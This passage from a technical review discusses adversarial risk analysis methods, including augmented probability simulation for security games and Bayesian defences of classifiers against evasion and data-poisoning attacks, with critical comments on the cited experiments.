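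A large H can also make the walk get stuck. Suppose H = 20 at level 7, where attacking has an expected utility of 1.247 and doing nothing has a utility of 1. A successful attack has a utility of 7.17 and a failed one 0.59, so most of the benefit comes from the one attack in ten that succeeds. A batch of 20 simulated attacks has a utility product above 1 only if at least five succeed, which happens in 4 per cent of batches. But from a batch with six successes, the walk accepts a proposal to do nothing only about once in 81 tries. The long-run frequencies are still correct, but a run of 100 steps could favour either attacking or doing nothing.

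### The comparison with plain Monte Carlo

Ekin and colleagues count how many random draws each method needs. Plain Monte Carlo simulates Q outcomes for each of the attacker's n_A options and P outcomes for each of the defender's n_D options. If the defender is uncertain about the attacker, it also draws J possible attackers. APS runs an outer walk of N steps and, at each step, an inner walk of M steps.

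| Game | Plain Monte Carlo | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | n_D × (n_A × Q + P) | N × (2M + 3) + 2M + 2 |
| Uncertain attacker | n_D × [J × (n_A × Q + 2) + 2P] | N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4 |

The APS formulas don't contain n_D or n_A, so Ekin and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation APS needs does not depend on the size of the decision spaces. They tested the two methods on a game in which each player commits a share of resources between 0 and 1 to a server. Each player has 11 options at a precision of 0.1 and 101 at a precision of 0.01. The researchers increased the number of samples until 90 per cent of repeated runs found the optimum.

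The published formulas for a known attacker assume one simulated outcome per step (H = 1). In this test, APS used H = 900 in the outer walk and H = 20 in the inner walk at the coarser precision, and 6,000 and 100 at the finer precision. The third column below applies the formulas to the reported sample sizes, and the fourth also counts the extra simulated outcomes.

| Precision | Method | Draws by formula | Draws with copies | Seconds |
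|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Monte Carlo | 23,100 | 23,100 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | APS | 12,382 | about 180,000 | 0.240 |
| 0.01 | Monte Carlo | 73.4 million | 73.4 million | 13.479 |
| 0.01 | APS | 61,102 | about 4.8 million | 2.461 |

The formula predicts that APS would be faster at both precisions, by a factor of 1,200 at the finer one. APS was actually 34 times slower at the coarser precision and 5.5 times faster at the finer one. Counting the copies correctly predicts which method is faster at each precision.

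APS still scales better. Its running time grew about tenfold between the two precisions, while Monte Carlo's grew about 1,900-fold by the tabulated times (the paper's text gives a factor of 200). At a precision of 0.001, Monte Carlo found no stable solution even with 10 million outer samples. But the computation APS needs does depend on the decision space, through N and H. A finer grid puts the best defence next to others that are almost as good, and separating them takes a sharper peak and a longer walk. Between the two precisions, the number of outcomes simulated in the outer walk rose from 54,000 to 1.8 million.

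The test also used a known attacker, so the timings don't measure the nested method for an uncertain one. Each player chose only a single number, and a random walk over many variables can take far longer to find the peak. Ekin and colleagues acknowledge that the power method may not be feasible for high-dimensional decisions without modification, and recommend raising H gradually for them.

Realistic problems can easily have that many dimensions. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) counted the computations needed when both players divide their resources among several targets in steps of 10 per cent. Going from two targets to five raises each player's options from 11 to 1,001. The number of simulated attackers and the integrals over outcomes also grow, so the exact calculation goes from about 1 million computations to 10 quadrillion.

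El-Amine keeps the list of options but varies the number of simulations each one gets. The method, optimal computing budget allocation, simulates each defence briefly and then uses most of the remaining simulations on the ones that could still be best. In tests it outperformed a greedy search with random restarts, which analysts had used to plan security for a railway operator. It still has to try every defence at least once, and El-Amine mentions the 1999 version of APS as one way to narrow the list first. Ekin and colleagues suggest the opposite order, using Monte Carlo to find the promising region and then APS to search inside it.

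### The denial-of-service case

Ekin and colleagues also applied APS to a company whose competitor may launch a distributed denial-of-service attack, flooding its website with traffic. The company chooses among 40 levels of cloud protection, from 0 to 195 gigabits per second. The competitor chooses how many days to attack, from 0 to 30, and gains the customers the company loses.

With no protection, the company forecasts a 30-day attack by its competitor, and 5 gbps barely changes this. At 10 gbps the forecast splits between long and short attacks, because small changes in the competitor's assumed judgements produce large changes in his best choice. At 15 gbps the company forecasts no attack. Larger plans have almost the same expected utility as 15 gbps, so the first histogram of defences was too flat to show which was best. Raising H made 15 gbps, the cheapest plan that deters him, stand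 out.

The case uses detailed inputs, but it doesn't need a method for large decision spaces because there are only 1,240 combinations of defence and attack. Ekin and colleagues estimated the forecast for each defence separately before running the defender's walk. The constant in the printed loss formula also looks ten times too large. The company is supposed to lose its whole €1.5 million market share after 120 to 192 hours offline, but with this constant it would lose it in 12 to 19 hours. If the code contains the same constant, it exaggerates what the competitor can gain, and the company may be buying more protection than it needs.

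### Many decisions on both sides

*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* extends APS to bi-agent influence diagrams (BAIDs) with several decisions per player, any of which may be continuous. The discrete algorithm from 2019 removes nodes one at a time, whereas the new method uses APS to handle a player's last decision together with all the chance nodes that would have to be removed before it. This gives the best decision for one state of information, and its expected utility becomes the payoff for the previous stage.

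Grouping the nodes also saves a hard calculation. Suppose the defender sees a signal x₂ and must choose d, while her utility depends on d and on a hidden fact x₁. Bayes' rule gives

p(x₁|x₂) = p(x₂|x₁) p(x₁) / p(x₂).

The denominator, an integral over every possible x₁, can be hard to compute. But it is the same for every d, so it can't affect which d is best. So APS can sample from u_D(x₁, d) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₁), which uses only the probabilities in the original diagram.

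The full algorithm works backwards through both players' diagrams:

1. Take the defender's last unsolved decision.
2. If she already has a forecast for every attack that affects it, solve it with APS. Store the best choice for each state of information, and update the beliefs she attributes to the attacker about this decision.
3. If a forecast is missing, take the attacker's last unsolved decision instead. Draw his utility and probabilities many times, solve his problem with APS for each draw, and store the resulting forecast.
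4. Repeat until no defender decisions remain.

A game with n defender decisions and m attacker decisions takes n + m of these reductions.

The update in step 2 requires a substantial judgement from the analyst. The attacker's assumed beliefs about the defender's choices start out vague. Once the algorithm has found the defender's best later move, the analyst can centre the attacker's beliefs on that move, with some spread. The paper describes its attacker as treating the defender as non-strategic, but an attacker with these updated beliefs predicts her reaction rather well. How accurately he predicts it depends on the spread the analyst chooses.

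### The disinformation case

In the paper's example, a country faces a foreign disinformation campaign during a pandemic. The campaign encourages behaviour that spreads infection, which could overwhelm the public hospitals. The defender first chooses d₁, the share of her budget to spend on preparation. At the same time, the attacker chooses a₁, his investment in better tools such as more sophisticated bots. His intelligence service then learns d₁, and he picks the intensity of the campaign, a₂. The defender recognises the campaign to some degree θ₁ and chooses her countermeasures d₂. All five quantities range from 0 to 1. The outcome is the number of people affected.

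Choosing d₁ requires knowing how well the defender will do later for any combination of d₁, a₂ and θ₁. No program can solve the later problem at every point of a continuous space, so the paper solves it on a grid and trains a neural network to estimate the results at other points.

For the defender's last decision, the grid has 21 values of each variable, or 9,261 points (misprinted as 9,621). For the attacker's last decision, it has 1,681 combinations of d₁ and a₁, with 100 simulated attackers at each, so the program solves the attacker's problem 168,100 times. One network learns the distribution of the resulting attacks, and another learns the expected utilities the attackers achieve. The program then draws 10,000 values of a₁ and uses all these results to choose d₁.

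The defender should spend 70 per cent of her preparation budget. She expects the attacker to invest almost nothing in better tools and not to attack once he sees her preparation. In the less likely case that he invests everything, she expects an attack at full intensity and should respond with all her countermeasures. If she has chosen another level of preparation and barely recognises the campaign, she should usually spend nothing on countermeasures, because they would be ineffective. But above an attack intensity of about 0.9, she should spend heavily, because even inefficient measures may prevent severe consequences.

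The paper plots its forecast as the average of the 100 simulated attacks at each grid point and interprets values between 0 and 1 as attacks of moderate intensity. This interpretation is doubtful, because an average of 0.5 could also mean that half the simulated attackers do nothing and half attack at full strength. A defender who prepared for a moderate attack would then be preparing for one that no simulated attacker makes. The fitted two-component mixture distributions can distinguish these cases.

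### What the networks add and cost

The paper calls its method the first general solution to Shachter's 1986 problem of influence diagrams with several decision-makers. Its main theoretical result is that the algorithm finds the defender's best policy in any "proper" BAID, from the perspective of adversarial risk analysis. The paper also states that the algorithm applies directly only when decisions and outcomes are discrete and few. In continuous games like the disinformation case, the recommendation also depends on how accurate the networks are. The paper checks each network on held-out data, but a small average error does not guarantee a good decision, since an error near the best d₁ can matter more than a larger one elsewhere. Errors from the last stage also affect the solutions for earlier stages.

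The grids bring back some of the computation that APS was meant to avoid. If the defender's last decision depended on one more variable, a grid with the same spacing would need 194,481 points instead of 9,261, and with two more it would need about 4.1 million. The analyst could use fewer, scattered points and rely more on the network. Four decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 are a real advance on the two in the earlier game, but far fewer than the attacker's 35,893 variables in the wine experiment. The gradient method had an advantage there, however, because the attacker's goals were known exactly.

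## Protecting machine learning models against an uncertain attacker

A spam filter receives a message x′ that an attacker may have altered. The defender could classify it better if she knew the original, x, but many originals could have become the same x′. The probability she assigns to each original depends on her beliefs about the attacker. The defences that Ríos Insua, Naveiro and their co-authors have published since 2018 differ mainly in how they handle these unseen originals.

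### Averaging over the possible originals

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, proposed a filter called ACRA that considers every original. They assume that the training data is clean and that only spam gets altered. On receiving x′, the defender picks the label c, spam or good, that maximises

u_D(c, spam) p(spam) Σ_x p_D(x→x′|x, spam) p(x|spam) + u_D(c, good) p(good) p(x′|good).

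The sum runs over all the originals that could have become x′, including x′ itself. Ordinary training on clean mail supplies every probability except p_D(x→x′|x, spam), the chance that a spammer who starts with x sends x′. The defender forecasts this using adversarial risk analysis. She must also estimate how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to catch each version of his message. Naveiro and colleagues centre her estimate on the filter's and add some spread, which stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs after one step.

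An example with invented numbers illustrates the sum. Suppose 40 per cent of mail is spam, and message x′ has probability 0.10 in good mail and 0.02 in spam. A filter that ignores the attacker calculates the probability that x′ is spam as 0.4 × 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10), or 0.12. Now suppose another message x has probability 0.30 in spam, and spammers change it into x′ half the time. This adds 0.15 to the probability of x′ in spam, making it 0.17, and the probability that x′ is spam rises to 0.53. A defender who counts all errors equally would now block x′. One of the other utilities that Naveiro and colleagues tested gives 1 for a correct label, −1 for delivering spam and −2 for blocking good mail. With that utility, she would block a message only if its probability of being spam were above 0.6, so she would still deliver x′.

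They tested ACRA on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, using the one-word attack that made a standard filter miss half the spam. ACRA missed 18 per cent of the spam and labelled 91.9 per cent of the emails correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the unprotected filter under the same attack.

ACRA even beat the unprotected filter's accuracy on unattacked mail, which Rios Insua and colleagues give as 88.6 per cent. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word takes the spammer little effort, so he rarely leaves spam untouched. A message that looks like untouched spam is therefore more likely to be good mail, and ACRA blocks less good mail by mistake. This advantage could disappear if the spammer stopped altering his messages.

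The test also favoured ACRA because the spammer's true gains and costs were at the centre of the defender's distributions. Naveiro and colleagues then made the spammer's beliefs about the filter differ from what the defender assumed. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 87 per cent, and it did better than a game-theoretic filter that treated those beliefs as known. When the spammer behaved as assumed, the two filters performed about equally well, and giving ACRA too much uncertainty made it worse.

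### Too many originals to list

The number of possible originals grows quickly with the number of changes the attacker can make. A message containing 20 of the filter's words has 21 possible originals if the spammer added at most one word, 211 if he added at most two, and about a million if he could add any number. The defender has to simulate many spammers for each possible original.

Naveiro and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling the originals. With half as many samples as originals, accuracy was 90.5 per cent and the typical message took half the time. With a tenth as many, accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent. When the attacker added two words, sampling at the one-half rate gave accuracy between 82 and 96 per cent on three email collections, compared with 53 to 80 per cent without protection.

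They also suggested that APS might forecast attacks and choose the label in a single stage. Rios Insua and colleagues still listed this as future work in 2020, and none of the later defences described here uses nested APS.

Even small greyscale images are too numerous to list. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives the example of images with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 possible values per pixel, of which there are about 10^1888.

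### Simulating originals until one fits

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, replace the list with approximate Bayesian computation, a method that simulates data and keeps the simulations that resemble what was observed. For each x′ the defender receives, she repeats four steps:

1. Draw an original x from a model of clean data.
2. Draw its label from the classifier's probabilities, p(y|x).
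3. If the label is malicious, draw an attacker and find his best alteration of x. Otherwise leave x alone.
4. Keep x if the result is close enough to x′.

She then averages p(y|x) over the originals she kept. ACRA needs a classifier that models how likely each message is within each class. The new method also works with classifiers that only give the probability of each class, and it allows more than two classes.

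The final average wastes some information because it discards the labels drawn in step 2. Attackers in this model alter only malicious items, so any original that changed in step 3 must be malicious. Counting the labels of the kept originals would take this into account without extra computation.

Gallego and colleagues tested the method on software files described by 76 yes-or-no features. The classifier had to sort them into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs, and the attacker could change one feature of each malicious file.

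| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 0.68 |
| Unprotected, attacked | 0.52 |
| Treating all originals one change away as equally likely | 0.52 |
| Simulating the attacker | 0.66 |

The third row shows that averaging over nearby originals doesn't help by itself. The gain came from modelling which alterations the attacker would choose, although the defender's distributions were again centred on the attacker's true values.

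Step 4 is the bottleneck. Gallego and colleagues had 76 features but compared only the 12 most relevant ones and accepted imperfect matches. If the features were independent coin tosses, about one simulation in 315 would match on those 12 with at most one difference, but fewer than one in 10^22 would match on all 76. Each rejected simulation of a malicious file also wastes the computation spent solving an attacker's problem. Comparing only a few summary features helps, but it requires knowing which ones matter, which is hard for the pixels of an image.

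### Moving the work into training

The second method in Gallego and colleagues trains the classifier to give the same answer before and after an attack, so the defender does not have to reconstruct the original x from the attacked x′. Reconstruction would require inverting the attacker's behaviour. During training the defender already has the originals, so she only needs to simulate attacks on them. The method needs a classifier that is differentiable in its parameters, such as a neural network.

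For a training input x with label y and a simulated alteration x′, training maximises

log p(y|x, β) + log p(y|x′, β) − |f_β(x) − f_β(x′)| − |log p(x|β) − log p(x′|β)|,

where β stands for the network's weights and f_β for the raw scores it gives each class. The first two terms reward correct labels with and without the attack. The third penalises any change in the scores. The last penalises the network for treating the altered input as more or less probable than the original. A classifier doesn't normally assign probabilities to inputs, but one can read the exponential of each score as an unnormalised joint probability of input and label. The unknown normalising constant cancels in the difference.

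The algorithm trains several copies of the network at once:

1. For each copy, draw the number of attack steps and their size at random.
2. Alter the training input with that many gradient steps, each of which lowers the probability of the correct label, and add random noise at every step.
3. Update the copy's weights with a gradient step on the objective, again with noise.
4. After training, classify each new input as it arrives by averaging the copies' predictions.

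The noise in step 3 makes the copies approximate draws from a posterior distribution over weights, and their spread also represents what the attacker doesn't know about the network. Step 2 resembles the simulated attacker in the gradient methods for Stackelberg games, but the weight update, as written, treats the finished attack as fixed instead of differentiating through the attacker's steps.

The defender is uncertain about less here than in ACRA, where she was unsure of the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs. The attacker always wants the network to be wrong, and she is unsure mainly about how he searches for an alteration and how well he knows the network.

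Gallego and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They report that the added uncertainty substantially improved robustness against both a one-step and a multi-step gradient attack. The attack changed the average log probability that the network gave its inputs by 2.20 without a defence, 1.76 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.07 with the new method. The small change under the new method mostly confirms that training worked as intended, because the last term of the objective penalises this change directly. The journal version appeared in 2024.

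### Bayesian models are vulnerable too

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents gradient attacks on Bayesian models. The attacks need only samples from the model's predictions. Some researchers had hoped that Bayesian models would be protected because they average their predictions over many plausible parameter values. In one test, a winery slightly misreports its measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network, which raises the predicted probability that the wine scores above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

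The attacks can also target the model's uncertainty, which operators often use to detect inputs unlike the training data. On MNIST, a small change to digit images raised the network's uncertainty so much that the uncertainty became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. In the wine test, an attacker who had the network's training data but didn't know its architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. Hiding the model therefore offers limited protection if the data is available.

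### A framework for both kinds of defence

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) then put the earlier ideas into a common form in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They describe the attacker by an adversarial channel, p(x′|x, θ), which is the probability of each altered input x′ given the original input x and the model's parameters θ. The channel can be random noise, a standard attack with random settings, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network trained to cause errors. It supports two defences.

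The reactive defence leaves training alone and reasons back from x′ to the original, as ACRA does. It uses the training inputs x_i as the candidate originals. For one draw of the parameters, it predicts

Σ_i w_i p(y|x_i, θ), with w_i = p(x′|x_i, θ) / Σ_k p(x′|x_k, θ).

An offline version averages this over posterior draws of θ with equal weights. An online version gives more weight to draws that make the observed x′ more probable. Both need training data in memory at test time and a formula for the channel's probabilities, but multi-step attacks usually have no such formula. Randomized smoothing, an existing defence that averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, is the special case where the channel is Gaussian noise, all originals are equally likely beforehand, and a single estimate replaces the posterior.

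The proactive defence changes the training. It pretends that each training label came from an unseen altered version of the input, so the likelihood of a label becomes an average over attacks:

p(y_i|x_i, θ) = ∫ p(y_i|x′, θ) p(x′|x_i, θ) dx′.

Arce and colleagues call the posterior based on this robust likelihood the robust posterior. It needs no model of how likely each input is and no search for the original inputs, and predictions take no longer than with an ordinary Bayesian model. The method becomes standard adversarial training if the channel always produces the worst possible attack and a single best estimate with a flat prior replaces the posterior.

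### Making the robust likelihood trainable

Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible for a neural network. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution q(θ) to the posterior by maximising

E_q[Σ_i log E_{x′} p(y_i|x′, θ)] − KL(q‖p).

The last term measures how far q has moved from the prior. Plugging a few sampled attacks into the logarithm of an average over attacks gives a biased gradient. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so moving the log inside the average gives a lower bound whose gradient can be estimated from samples without bias.

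Suppose two equally likely attacks leave the correct label with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The exact objective, the log of the mean, is log 0.5 = −0.69, while the bound, the mean of the logs, is −1.20. The exact objective weights the gradient of each attack's log probability in proportion to the probability left on the correct label, so the failed attack gets 90 per cent of the weight and the successful one gets 10 per cent. The bound gives them 50 per cent each, and so gives more weight to harmful attacks than the exact likelihood does. This is arguably what a defender wants, but the result no longer approximates her original posterior.

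Arce and colleagues compute the gradient by writing the altered input as a smooth function of the original input, the parameters and random noise. Their formula therefore accounts for how the attack changes with the weights, as in the Stackelberg algorithms.

### How well the defences work

Arce and colleagues tested a small Bayesian network on MNIST against a 50-step gradient attack. The attack strength, meaning the largest allowed distance between the original and altered images, was 2.

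| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| One-step channel, half clean data | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Learned attacker, half clean data | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mixture channel | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Reactive defence, online | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Without clean data, accuracy on unattacked images fell to 0.84 for the one-step channel and 0.59 for the learned attacker. The mixture was random noise 40 per cent of the time and noisy one-step attacks with three different aims the rest of the time. The main text also lists multi-step attacks, but the exact recipe in the supplement has none. So the network learned from one-step attacks of strength 1 and still resisted many 50-step attacks of strength 2.

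The comparison with adversarial training is weaker than it looks because the baseline took only one step to search for the worst attack during training, while the standard version takes many. The baseline's accuracy was 0.44 against one-step attacks and 0.14 against 50-step ones. Training on multi-step attacks would probably have raised the second figure considerably, though it would have required more computation. The experiments don't include that comparison, so we can't conclude from them that a random channel beats adversarial training at its best.

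Even the one-step result is odd. The baseline and the one-step channel both trained on half clean and half attacked images, and the described difference is the noise added to the attacked ones. Yet the channel scored 0.81 against one-step attacks, nearly twice the baseline's 0.44. Poor tuning of the baseline might explain part of the gap in scores.

The reactive defence has the highest accuracy under attack, but it took 2,470 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.60 for an ordinary prediction, even with only 100 training images as candidate originals and five draws of the parameters. Its probabilities were also poor, with an average penalty for misplaced confidence (the negative log-likelihood) of 3.46 on unattacked images, against 0.22 for the mixture. A defender who uses the probabilities to weigh the consequences of errors might prefer the mixture despite its lower accuracy under attack.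 Arce and colleagues don't state whether the attack took the averaging over originals into account. If it targeted only the underlying network, the reactive defence's reported accuracy of 0.81 is too optimistic.

The defences had mixed results on regression. On the wine-quality data, the 50-step attack raised the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19 points, on a scale that goes up to 10. The mixture kept the error to 1.09, and the learned attacker kept it to 0.90. On California house prices, however, the mixture did worse under the same attack than no defence, with an error of 0.52 against 0.43, while the learned attacker did slightly better, at 0.41.

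The proactive defence adds little computation when it simulates one-step attacks. A training step on MNIST took 4.69 milliseconds instead of 2.48. Simulating a 50-step attack would need about 50 gradient calculations per batch, so computation would rise sharply with stronger attackers. The largest network protected in these experiments is the 2020 digit classifier, with 39,760 parameters, and none of the experiments involves a language model.

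### Attacks on the training data

All these defences rely on clean training data. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, November 2026) examines an attacker who can delete or duplicate a few observations before a Bayesian model is fitted. The attacker may want to shift a single estimate or make the defender choose a different action.

The attack gives each observation a weight of 0 if it is deleted, 1 if it is unchanged, and a higher whole number if it is duplicated. The effect of changing a weight on the targeted quantity equals the covariance, across posterior samples, between that quantity and the observation's log-likelihood, so the attacker needs only posterior samples to calculate it. To lower an estimate, he deletes observations with a positive covariance or duplicates those with a negative one. In the experiments, deleting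 a handful of observations was enough to reverse a decision.

This attacker knows the data, the model and, when he targets a decision, the defender's utility function. The work proposes no defence, but a defender could run the same calculation on her own data to see how few observations her decision depends on.
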